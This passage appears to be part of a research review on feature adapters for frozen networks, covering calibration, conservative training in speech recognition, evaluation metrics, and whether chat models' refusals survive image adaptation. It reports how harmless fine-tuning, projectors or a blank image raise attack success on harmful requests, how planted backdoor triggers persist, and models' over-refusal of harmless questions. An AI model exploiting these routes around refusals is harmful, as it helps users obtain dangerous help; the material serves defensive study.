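An adapter can restore a network's labels without restoring its confidence. Murphy and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions about the end of training, that the predicted class depends only on the direction of the feature vector. Its length multiplies all the class scores. If a two-class network gives scores of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 73%. Doubling the length of the feature vector changes the scores to 4 and 2, which raises the probability to 88% but leaves the label the same.

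They compared the features of noisy ImageNet images with those of the clean originals. Subtracting the average raised the cosine similarity from −0.44 to 0.49, where 1 means identical directions. The average difference in length fell only from 4.33 to 3.64. The map therefore recovered much of the direction, which determines the label, but little of the length, which affects confidence.

Even so, calibration was at least as good as without adaptation in nine of twelve combinations of network and dataset. A similar shift in FOA worsened calibration in the one network discussed earlier, so the effect probably depends on the model and data.

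Sabour and colleagues measured calibration for PEA, which aligns features at every block, and for their own adapters. The table gives the average calibration error in points at the highest corruption severity. In the last row, the system also adjusts the strength of each adapter on each batch to make the predictions more confident.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
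| No adaptation | 13.5 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| PEA | 11.4 | 18.0 | 33.4 |
| Low-rank adapters | 11.7 | 8.5 | 17.8 |
| Low-rank adapters, adjusted strength | 8.2 | 8.1 | 13.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, PEA raised accuracy by 14 points but also raised calibration error by almost eight points. On ImageNet-C, calibration error nearly tripled. A monitoring system that passes uncertain cases to a person would then pass on too few, even though the network makes fewer mistakes overall. The low-rank adapters did better, but on ImageNet-C they too were worse calibrated than the unadapted network. Adjusting their strength helped in all three columns, but in CLIP it raised calibration error on ImageNet-C from 4.5 to 12.9 points, compared with 4.1 without adaptation. These results are from single runs by the developers of the competing method.

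Other methods of test-time adaptation show the same split between accuracy and confidence. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which covers methods that update weights, found that calibration error tends to rise as the adapted model overtakes the original in accuracy. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) studied models trained on images and text, and found that adaptation sharpened predictions even on images whose predicted class stayed the same. Agreement on labels therefore doesn't show that confidence is preserved. Adaptation doesn't always worsen calibration, though, and Feature Restoration improved it while moving features back towards the originals.

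There is much less evidence on attacks. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measured accuracy when an attacker had altered every target image. On the LabelMe photographs, a plain source model was 20.4% accurate, Tent 16.0%, and a source model trained to resist attacks 53.7%. On the VOC2007 photographs, Tent did better than the plain model (21.5% against 8.7%) but much worse than the resistant one (48.5%). Tent updates weights, so these figures are only indirect evidence about feature adapters.

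Nobody appears to have published a test of adversarial resistance, or of the detection of unfamiliar inputs, for a frozen network with a feature adapter. There are reasons to expect problems with both. A map that stretches features also stretches an attacker's changes, as in the example of the shrinking scanner. Methods that match statistics can hide unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a source feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a detector flags values below −1 or above 5. A batch of blank slides has values around 10, also with a standard deviation of 1. Without adaptation, the detector flags every slide. Matching the batch's mean to the source's moves the values to around 2, so the detector flags almost none of them.

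A deployed detector can also make the opposite error and raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. Features like those from Balogh and Jelasity's task-trained maps, which gave accurate labels but looked unfamiliar, would cause this.

### Conservative training

A few recorded sentences seldom contain every sound of a language, so speech researchers met the problem of missing inputs early. *Adaptation of Artificial Neural Networks Avoiding Catastrophic Forgetting* (Albesano, Gemello and colleagues, 2006) explains why ordinary training damages a network's recognition of the missing sounds. In each frame of audio, the training target is 1 for the sound spoken and 0 for all the others. A sound that never occurs in the recordings has a target of 0 in every frame, so the network learns not to output it. Freezing the output layer does not prevent this, because the adapter can move all the features away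 from the region where that layer recognises the missing sound.

Conservative training changes the targets. If p₀ is the original network's output for a frame x, the targets become

- p₀(c | x) for each sound c that is missing from the recordings,
- 1 − Σ_j p₀(j | x) for the sound spoken, summing over the missing sounds j, and
- 0 for every other sound in the recordings.

Suppose a language has four vowels and the recordings contain only "a" and "e". For a frame of "a", the original network outputs 0.6 for "a", 0.2 for "e", 0.15 for "o" and 0.05 for "u". Ordinary training would use the targets 1, 0, 0 and 0. Conservative training uses 0.8, 0, 0.15 and 0.05, which keeps the original scores for the missing vowels.

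Albesano and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem. A small network learned to assign points in a plane to 16 rectangular classes with 95.9% accuracy. The adaptation data covered only two neighbouring classes and moved the border between them. The table gives the accuracy over all 16 classes after adaptation.

| What training adjusts | Ordinary targets | Conservative training | Stored border examples |
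|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 83.1 | 89.8 | 96.8 |
| Linear layer before the network | 42.6 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| Linear layer before the output layer | 65.4 | 86.7 | 96.8 |

With ordinary targets, both frozen networks lost more accuracy than the fully retrained one. The linear layer before the output layer raised accuracy on the two classes in the adaptation data to 99.6% and 97.2%, so a test on only those classes would have shown an improvement. But average accuracy on the other fourteen classes fell from about 96% to about 61%, if the classes count equally. All the classes share one map, so moving the border between two classes also moves other borders. The layer before the network had only six adjustable values and did worst.

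The last column shows the effect of adding data from the missing classes. Albesano and colleagues selected source examples near the borders of those classes, where the original network was least certain, and trained on them with the original network's outputs as targets. This restored full accuracy in two of the three cases. The method needs stored source data, which in this test amounted to 19% of the original training set. When training adjusted every weight, however, 512 representative points (1.3%) still gave 94.1% accuracy. Albesano and colleagues had not yet tried the method on real speech.

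For real speech, they adapted the Italian recogniser described earlier to three tasks, then tested it on general speech. The table gives the word error rate on general speech after adaptation with a linear layer before the output layer. The rate before adaptation was 29.3%.

| Adaptation data | Ordinary targets | Conservative training |
|---|---|---|
| 9,325 city names | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| 30 command words | 63.7 | 45.3 |
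| Digits spoken in a car | 152.1 | 44.2 |

Ordinary training did more damage, and conservative training helped more, when the recordings covered less of the language. With the city names, which cover the sounds well, conservative training made no difference, and the adapted recogniser still made over a third more errors than the original. Missing sounds therefore explain only part of the damage. In each case, conservative training was nearly as accurate as ordinary training on the task itself. For example, the error on command words fell from 3.8% without adaptation to 2.1% with ordinary targets and 2.3% with conservative training.

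This test combines two of the four claims, because the general speech was recorded outside the car, so both the words and the recording conditions differed from those the digit adapter was trained on. Testing on general speech recorded in the same car would show whether the map had learned to correct the car's noise for sounds that were not in its training data.

Conservative training also has a gap by design, because it trains only on sounds present in the recordings. If the recordings contain the speaker's "a" but not their "o", it preserves how the "o" output responds to the speaker's "a" but provides no check on how the network responds to the speaker's "o".

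Later systems apply the idea to every class. Wang and colleagues describe a penalty that mixes the ordinary target with the original network's output in proportions 1 − ρ and ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the targets in the vowel example become 0.8, 0.1, 0.075 and 0.025. *Listen, Attend, Spell and Adapt* (2019) added linear hidden layers to a newer kind of recogniser that produces text directly from audio, and found this penalty crucial.

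Recent speech models still forget languages they knew when they are adapted to new ones. In *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026), adapting only the encoder, which processes the audio, improved recognition of the new languages but left the model with a 31.3% word error rate on English. Keeping the decoder, which produces the text, fixed did not protect English when the encoder's features changed. Adapting only the decoder left the English error rate at 18.3%, but the model did not learn the new languages effectively.

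Narrow adaptation data don't always cause harm. When Murphy and colleagues estimated their average feature from 50 images of a single ImageNet class, accuracy on the other 999 classes rose by more than three points. Their map has no trainable weights and moves every feature by the same vector, so it can't learn to suppress a class. Corruption also moves the features of different classes in a similar direction. But a single vector can't correct anything more complicated than a common shift.

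The kinds of shift in the adaptation data matter, as do the kinds of content. Sabour and colleagues trained their adapters on 14 corruptions at a time and tested them on the fifteenth. The version trained without clean images raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 61.6% to 74.9%, but accuracy on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, fell from 54.1% to 45.3%. With clean images as training targets, it rose to 75.0%.

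A system that adapts during use can also check whether adaptation has harmed its performance on classes that have stopped appearing. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) keep one past input for each predicted class in *The Batch Size Can Be One*. They use these inputs to limit changes to the features of absent classes, and reset the model if classifying the inputs again reveals a collapse. This can protect only classes that have already appeared. The same limit matters for language models, because the requests they should refuse may never occur in the adaptation data.

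### Faults that carry over

A map that restores the source features also restores the frozen layers' errors on them. Suppose a network learned from biased training data that a ruler in a photograph of skin indicates cancer. If the adapter makes a new camera's features match the old camera's, rulers will still cause false alarms.

Planted faults behave in the same way. Suppose an attacker trained the network to label any slide with a small yellow dot as normal. A new scanner that records yellow faintly might stop the trigger from working, and a correct adapter would make it work again, provided that the layers below the adapter still carry a trace of the dot. We can conclude this without an experiment because the network's layers are frozen.

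Training on the task loss might remove such a fault if the labelled target data contradict it. The adapted network would then be better, but it would not have preserved the original behaviour.

Penalties that keep an adapted network close to the original can also preserve its errors. In the vowel example, suppose the original network gives "o" a probability of 0.7 when a new speaker says "a". Conservative training then sets the target for "o" at 0.7 and for "a" at no more than 0.3, so the adapter learns to keep the mistake it was meant to correct. This may partly explain why conservative training did worse in the car, where a linear layer in front of the recogniser lowered the digit error from 24.0% to 11.0% with ordinary targets, but only to 15.3% with conservative training.

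*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) weakens the pull towards the original model when that model's predictions are uncertain. The paper acknowledges that a confidently wrong model would still count as reliable.

### How to evaluate an adapted network

Each of the four claims needs its own test, with its own inputs and its own reference.

| Claim | Inputs for the adapted system | Reference |
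|---|---|---|
| Source outputs stay the same | Source test data, passing through any domain detector | The original network on the same inputs |
| Target inputs get their counterparts' outputs | Target inputs with known source counterparts | The original network on the counterparts |
| Other properties survive | Ordinary, attacked and unfamiliar target inputs | The original network's calibration, resistance and detection on source versions |
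| Behaviour survives on missing inputs | Target inputs of kinds left out of the adaptation data | The original network on the counterparts, and on the target inputs themselves |

The reference has to be an untouched copy of the original network. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis warn against comparing a self-updating model to its previous state. If the model loses a tenth of a point on each batch, every step looks harmless, but after 100 batches it has lost ten points. Guha Majumdar and Saha started each method from a fresh copy for every condition, so that damage from one corruption could not affect the score on the next.

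Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose the original network classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly and the adapted one 700. The adapter may have corrected 100 errors and caused none, or corrected 250 and caused 150. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the negative flip rate, the share of all inputs that the original got right and the adapted model gets wrong:

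(1/N) Σ_i 1(ŷ⁰_i = y_i and ŷ_i ≠ y_i),

where ŷ⁰_i and ŷ_i are the two models' predictions and y_i is the correct label. In the second case the rate is 15%. *CLIPTTA* (2025) divides by the number of answers that were right to begin with, which gives 25%, and reports separately the share of wrong answers that adaptation corrected, here 250 of 400, or 62.5%.

These figures are more informative than agreement with the original network, which falls by the same amount whether the adapted network corrects an error or makes a new one. If the data include clean originals, agreement should be measured on all the class probabilities as well as the predicted label.

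If the network adapts during use, its calibration needs tracking over time. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) computes a cumulative error from all predictions since the start of the stream, so a long well-calibrated period can hide a later failure. For example, if the first 9,000 predictions are perfectly calibrated and the next 1,000 are all overconfident by 20 points, the cumulative error is at most 2 points. Also computing the error over recent predictions would reveal the change.

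Tests should also use both shuffled streams, where each batch contains a fair mix of classes, and streams sorted by class, where it doesn't. Both results are worth reporting, with clear labels to avoid the mix-up in Khazem and Mohamed Serouis's early tests. Running long streams without a reset shows whether errors build up. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse over 256 batches, which is a short run for a deployed system.

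Researchers should choose settings, including learning rates, stopping points and thresholds, without target labels, because a deployed system has none. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis fixed their thresholds once for all datasets. Murphy and colleagues took competing methods' settings from the original papers, but adjusted them slightly where the defaults caused a collapse. A hospital engineer without labels could not have known to make these adjustments, so those baselines may look more reliable than they would be in use.

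Finally, cases where a method changed nothing should be reported separately. The standard versions of Tent and EATA, a relative of Tent that learns only from images it selects as reliable, update batch-normalisation layers. Four of the six networks that Khazem and Mohamed Serouis tested on CIFAR-10-C have no such layers, so both methods returned exactly the original predictions on those four. Tent gained an average of 13.7 points on the other two. Averaging over all six would give a gain of 4.6 points, which would hide the lack of any change on four networks and understate the gain on the other two.

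A method can also be almost inactive without being identical to the original. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average from that of recomputing batch statistics alone, so nearly all of its 12.3-point gain came from the statistics rather than its training.

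## Whether a language model's safety training reaches images

Most chat models have learned from text to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence and similar harms. It is less clear whether they still refuse when an image accompanies or contains the request. When developers adapt a language model to read images, the data usually contain no requests that the model should refuse.

### Projectors

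A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, and its layers process the sequence of vectors. An image encoder also produces vectors, one for each patch of a picture, but the language model was not trained to process them. A small trained map, called a projector, converts them into vectors that the language model can process like those of tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that safety researchers often test, splits a picture into 24 × 24 patches, so its language model processes 576 image vectors along with the question.

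Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe the usual first stage of training. Developers freeze the image encoder g and the language model, and adjust only the projector A to minimise

−log P(caption | A(g(image))),

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the picture's caption. This is task-loss training, with the whole language model as h.

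Text-only requests do not pass through the projector, so a frozen language model answers and refuses them exactly as before. The same is not guaranteed for requests that include an image, because the language model never saw the projector's vectors during its safety training.

Most developers then add a second stage. *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage updates all the model's parameters on tasks that involve images. This changes the safety-trained language model, so if it stops refusing harmful requests, either stage may be the cause.

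### Misplaced features or missing examples

A frozen language model could still fail to refuse for two reasons. The projector might put image features outside the region that the safety training covers, or training on captions might never have required the projector to pass on the information the language model needs to refuse.

Suppose the language model refuses whenever an internal feature v exceeds 1, and that v is 2 for harmful text requests and 0 for harmless ones. If the projector's vectors lower v by 1.5 for every image, v is 0.5 for harmful image requests and −1.5 for harmless ones, so the model refuses none of them. Adding 1.5 to v would restore every refusal without any examples of refusals. If the projector instead drops the difference between harmful and harmless requests because captions don't require it, v might be 0 for both. No later correction could then separate them, and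 the projector would need training on data in which the difference matters.

Both failures can have the same cause. A caption loss lets the projector put image vectors anywhere that produces the right captions. Similarly, the task-trained maps of Balogh and Jelasity gave correct labels with features the receiving layers were not trained on.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured how much the usual training on images weakens refusals. They used automatic filters to remove unsafe text and pictures from LLaVA's training data, then trained LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on the rest without freezing it. Even with the unsafe data removed, attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on text-only tests. On tests with images it was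 96.2%. The model's refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, fell from 68.0% to 19.6%.

The rise on text cannot come from the projector, which plays no part in text-only requests. The language model had already lost many of its refusals, so the 96.2% cannot measure the projector's effect.

Lee and colleagues then froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals, and trained the others. This preserved much more safety on text than on images, where the improvement was modest. Freezing layers 15 to 31 instead did not prevent the decline in safety. The test differs from freezing the whole language model, because the frozen layers still received features from trained layers below them. But the result is consistent with the idea that frozen layers preserve safety on the kind of input they learned to handle and do much less for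 a new kind of input.

When Lee and colleagues added VLGuard, a dataset of image-based safety examples, to the training data, attack success fell from 96.2% to 3.1% on image tests but only from 54.4% to 44.8% on text tests. This favours the explanation that the original training data lacked refusals, although here the added examples changed the language model as well as the projector. The improvement on images was also uneven, with attack success at most 0.4% on two benchmarks but 39.5% on the third.

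Training on VLGuard afterwards brought attack success to 0.7% on both text and images. However, the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, and its average accuracy on ordinary image questions fell from 64.3% to about 42%.

### Low-rank adapters and RefusalGuard

Developers can leave every original weight untouched and still lose refusals. A low-rank adapter keeps a layer's weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two small trained matrices, so that the layer computes

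W₀v + (α/r) BAv,

where v is the layer's input, A and B here are the trained matrices, r is their small inner dimension and α is a scaling constant. Unlike a projector, the correction acts on every input, including typed requests that never appeared in its training data.

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, trained low-rank adapters for professional fields such as medicine on seven base models. Attack success averaged 69.8% when an adapter was trained only on material from its field, and 1.4% when the training also included safety examples. The base models had never learned to refuse, so the adapters had no refusals to remove. The experiment shows that harmless training in a specialist field does not create refusals.

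*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) provides better evidence on the loss of existing refusals. Asif and Amiri trained low-rank adapters on harmless data for models that already refused harmful requests, then ran three safety benchmarks. The table gives the range of attack success across the benchmarks, in per cent, for the adapters and for their own method, RefusalGuard.

| Model and harmless training data | Low-rank adapter | RefusalGuard |
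|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, school mathematics | 39–46 | 5–7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 34–39 | 3.5–5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medical questions | 33–38 | 4–5.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, general instructions | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 |

RefusalGuard is itself a feature adapter. It freezes the whole language model and trains small maps that edit the features at chosen layers. Before training, it finds a few directions in feature space that the original model uses for refusals. It then adds a penalty to the task loss,

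λ ‖P(A(v) − v)‖²,

where A(v) is the edited feature vector and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. If the only refusal direction is the first feature, a change of (3, 4) incurs a penalty of 9λ, and a change of (0, 5) incurs none. In the four set-ups in the table, the cost was between 1.7 and 3.7 points of accuracy on the task.

Asif and Amiri also tested different penalty strengths on LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose attack success was 7% before any training. After training, it was 7% with λ at 0.5, 12% with λ at 0.1, and 41% with no penalty. In that last run, every weight of the language model was frozen and only the features changed, so freezing did not protect the refusals.

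The penalty uses only the harmless training data, so it doesn't directly prevent changes to the features of harmful requests. The low attack success shows that the protection still extended to those features in these tests. All the tests used text, so they don't show whether the same directions control refusals of image requests.

### The image-text gap and REGAP

An early paper, *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), argues that inputs with images produce internal features unlike those of the text-only inputs the language model was optimised for, and that its safety training does not transfer to inputs with images.

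Yang and colleagues tested whether models with a larger gap are less safe. To measure the gap, they computed the Fréchet distance between the image vectors and the text vectors at each layer, added the distances over all layers and took the logarithm. The Fréchet distance compares means and covariances, and for a single feature it is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If text vectors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and image vectors have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

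They compared five models on 750 harmful requests, each with a related photograph. The correlation between the gap and the share of unsafe answers was 0.71 when they measured the gap in the finished models, and 0.78 when they measured it after the first stage of training. The two sets of gaps had a correlation of 0.93, so the gap arises while only the projector is training and mostly persists. However, neither 0.71 nor 0.78 is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above 0.88 with five models. The models also differ in their training data and methods.

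Their experiment is stronger evidence than these correlations. REGAP adds a term to the caption loss in the first stage:

(1/mn) Σ_a Σ_b ‖f_a − t_b‖²,

where the f_a are the m image vectors from the projector and the t_b are the n text vectors of the caption. Before this change, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another.

The penalty pulls every image vector towards the average of its caption's text vectors, which doesn't make the two distributions match. If a caption has two text vectors with values 1 and 3, an image vector at 5 contributes (16 + 4)/2 = 10, and the lowest possible contribution is 1, at their average of 2. Only the caption loss keeps the image vectors apart. A strong penalty would erase the information in the image, so the training scales the penalty to the size of the caption loss.

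The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for a version of LLaVA-1.5. The text-only column is for Vicuna-7B, the language model without images.

| Test | Text only | LLaVA-1.5 | With REGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with related photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| FigStep, a benchmark whose images carry the request | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

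REGAP recovered about 39% of the lost safety in the first test and 15% on average, but almost none on FigStep. It helped most when the harmful request was in the text and the photograph was only related to that request. The average score on general image benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.5, though these benchmarks don't measure needless refusals.

The partial recovery supports the idea that the gap contributes to the loss of safety, but it can't show how much, because REGAP narrowed the gap without closing it. The language model was also not frozen. Yang and colleagues ran every safety test after the second stage, because a model needs that stage to respond sensibly to requests, and they say it trains all the components.

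MiniGPT-4, another of the models they tested, may be an exception. Its developers designed it to train only a projection layer in both stages, and Yang and colleagues trained it with the official code. REGAP lowered its unsafe answers from 54.4% to 30.1%, the largest improvement of the three models. If the language model did stay frozen, changing only the projector's training removed almost half of the unsafe answers. But this MiniGPT-4 was a weak model to begin with, since it had trained on only part of its original data and could not follow the instructions in the other two benchmarks.

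Moving the features after training gave a similar partial recovery. Yang and colleagues tested CMRM, the method from *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, which shifts the features of image inputs towards those of text-only inputs during use. It lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 45.2% but raised the rate on three of the seven tests.

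### Blank images

A blank image contains no request, so if a user types the same harmful request with and without one, any change in how often the model refuses comes from the presence of an image rather than its content.

*VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports that attack success on LLaVA-1.5 for 100 harmful instructions was 15% with text alone and 34% with a blank image. The language model had been fine-tuned in the second stage of training, but the same finished model produced both figures, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference.

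VLM-Guard corrects the features during use, without changing any weights. It takes pairs of harmful and harmless questions in text, subtracts the features of one from the other, and finds the main directions of difference at each layer. When a new request looks harmful along the first of these directions, it replaces the features v with

v + α vVᵀV,

where the rows of V are the main directions and α sets the strength. If the only direction is the first feature and α is 0.5, the vector (2, 5) becomes (3, 5). Attack success with a blank image fell from 34% to 6%, and on 100 harmful instructions that combine text with an image it fell from 72% to 6%.

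The language layers could therefore still refuse image requests when their features moved far enough in a direction learned from text. But attack success on text alone also fell, from 15% to 4%, so the correction made the model stricter than it had originally been on text. The main results include attack success and the fluency of the answers, but not how often the corrected model refuses harmless requests.

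*VLM-GUARD* attributes the problem to image features that blur the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and supports this with a two-dimensional plot of LLaVA's features. Later measurements of refusals point to a different mechanism. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. It ran some models with reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings.

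Using both sets lets them separate a model's ability to tell the requests apart from its general readiness to refuse. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the function that turns a share into a position on a bell curve, then

separation = z(H) − z(F), and threshold = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

A higher threshold means fewer refusals overall. Clean, a version of LLaVA-1.5, refused 61.8% of harmful requests and 20.9% of harmless ones in text. The corresponding z values are 0.30 and −0.81, which give a separation of 1.11 and a threshold of 0.25. With a blank image, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%, which give a separation of 1.12 and a threshold of 1.10. The model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but it refused far fewer of both.

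The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making models more willing to answer in seven and less willing in ten. The table gives refusal rates for some of the models.

| Model | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | 61.8 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | 87.2 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 71.9 |
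| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 93.9 | 69.6 | 43.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9 | 92.5 | 4.5 | 15.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Separation fell in eight settings, rose in three and did not clearly change in 11. It fell most for Pixtral-12B, because the model's refusals of harmful requests halved while its refusals of harmless ones stayed about the same.

The language layers of most finished models like these have trained on images, so the results don't describe a frozen language model, but they do narrow the possible explanations. An image that moves the features into an unfamiliar region could make a model either stricter or looser, so the idea of misplaced features doesn't predict the loss of safety it was meant to explain. The developers' training may decide the direction. The two LLaVA versions come from VLGuard's developers, and judging by their names, only the Mixed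 version seems to have trained on image-based safety examples. If so, those examples trained the model to be more careful whenever the input includes an image, harmful or not.

Other experiments locate the effect inside the models. Most of the models receive the image after the typed request. Each position in these models depends only on earlier positions, so the features of the request are the same with or without the image, yet adding the image still changed refusals. Zhang and colleagues then blocked the positions after the image from reading it. In MiMo-VL, the image had lowered refusals of harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%, and the block raised them to 96.0%.

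They also measured how the image changes Qwen3-VL-8B's features on average, halfway up the network at the last position before the answer. Adding this average change to the features of 100 harmless requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from the features of the same requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had little effect. One fixed vector accounted for about half of the image's effect on refusals, so a simple feature map could undo much of that effect in this model.

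### Images that carry the harmful content

A blank image tests only whether safety training still works when an image is present. For it to work when the harmful content is in the image itself, the projector must also pass that content on in a form that the language model recognises as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models whose language layers had trained on images. The models refused 57.7% to 100% of harmful text requests, but 0.2% to 6.7% of requests to describe pictures from seven categories, including pornography, blood and guns. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the categories also include alcohol, cigarettes and knives, and a language model has little reason to refuse to describe a knife in text.

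Their remedy, SafeCLIP, uses a summary vector that the image encoder computes and that LLaVA normally discards. It compares this vector with short text descriptions of each category. If the picture matches one, it adds an instruction telling the model to refuse if the image is harmful. LLaVA-1.5 then refused 66.8% of the harmful pictures, with a false alarm on 3.2% of the neutral ones. The discarded vector, which the projector never received, therefore contained much of the information needed to recognise harmful pictures.

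Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, looked for harmful content inside the language model by measuring how closely the image vectors at each layer aligned with the vectors that Qwen2-VL uses for words such as "violence" and "illegal". In the early layers, the similarity was nearly the same for harmful requests that the model refused and those that it answered. In later layers it was lower for the requests that the model answered, and at the last layer the difference was large. The researchers call this risk signal dilution and attribute it to the projector, which they say places harmful images too far from the words for harm.

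But the difference was small just after the projector and grew inside the language model, so the language layers' processing of the vectors may matter as much. The images in the two groups also differed, and a more obviously harmful picture could lead to both a higher similarity and a refusal. The word vectors belong to the model's input layer, and features change their arrangement as they pass through a network, so the similarity could fall with depth for harmful text too. Running the same measurement on harmful text would show whether the decline is specific to images.

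The method adds the vectors of the harm-related words to the few image vectors that already resemble them, just before the first language layer. On JailbreakV-28K, a large safety benchmark, it lowered average attack success from 49.2% to 2.8% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 18.8% to 2.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while scores on a general benchmark of image questions fell by at most 0.4 points. It requires no training and changes no weights, but it started from finished models. LLaVA-1.6, for example, had already been through the second stage of training.

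Their results on another benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, need independent confirmation. For DeepSeek-VL, the attack success they report with their method is, to within rounding, 15.3% of the original figure in all 18 combinations of harm category and image type. Each competing defence's scores are also a constant fraction of the original. Separately measured rates would normally vary more.

If the gains on JailbreakV-28K hold up, they show that the language layers can act on harmful content in a picture once it resembles the words for harm. But the gains could appear even if the projector had placed the picture's own vectors correctly, because adding the word "illegal" to a request could by itself make a model more cautious.

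### An experiment to separate the explanations

The evidence favours a mix of two explanations, that the image features are misplaced and that the training data lacked refusals. Shifting the features helps, as it should if they are misplaced, but the shifts that came closest to eliminating unsafe answers also made the model more likely to refuse. Training on safety examples with images has a large effect, as it should if the training data lacked refusals, but in these studies it also changed the language model.

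A cleaner test would freeze the language model throughout and train only the projector, in four versions: on captions alone, on captions with REGAP's penalty, on captions plus harmful image requests paired with refusals, and on captions with both the penalty and the refusal examples. Each version would get the same requests as text, as text with a blank image, and with the request in the image. The requests would include harmless ones, to measure threshold and separation, and kinds of harm absent from the refusal examples.

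If the penalty alone restored refusals, misplaced features would be the main cause. If the refusal examples alone restored them while the image-text gap stayed as wide, the main cause would be the lack of such examples in the original training. Testing on kinds of harm left out of the examples would show whether the projector had reconnected images to the language model's existing safety training or had learned to trigger refusals only for the kinds it was shown. If no version worked, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's patch features could show whether they still carry the information needed to recognize harm.

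Another experiment would test whether a map fitted on harmless data also works for harmful requests. A picture of a written sentence has an exact counterpart in text, so a researcher could train the projector by matching the frozen language model's outputs for the picture to its outputs for the text, as Mai and colleagues did for vision models, using only harmless sentences. If the model then refused harmful requests in pictures as often as in text, and answered harmless ones as before, the safety training would have carried over without any refusals in the adaptation data.

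TGA, an earlier method with a similar aim, fine-tunes a model so that its internal features for a picture move towards those for a related text. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the fine-tuned model refused 21.2% of the harmful pictures, while the original LLaVA-1.5 refused at most 3.2% in any category. But captions leave out much of a picture, so they are weaker counterparts than the exact text of a written sentence.
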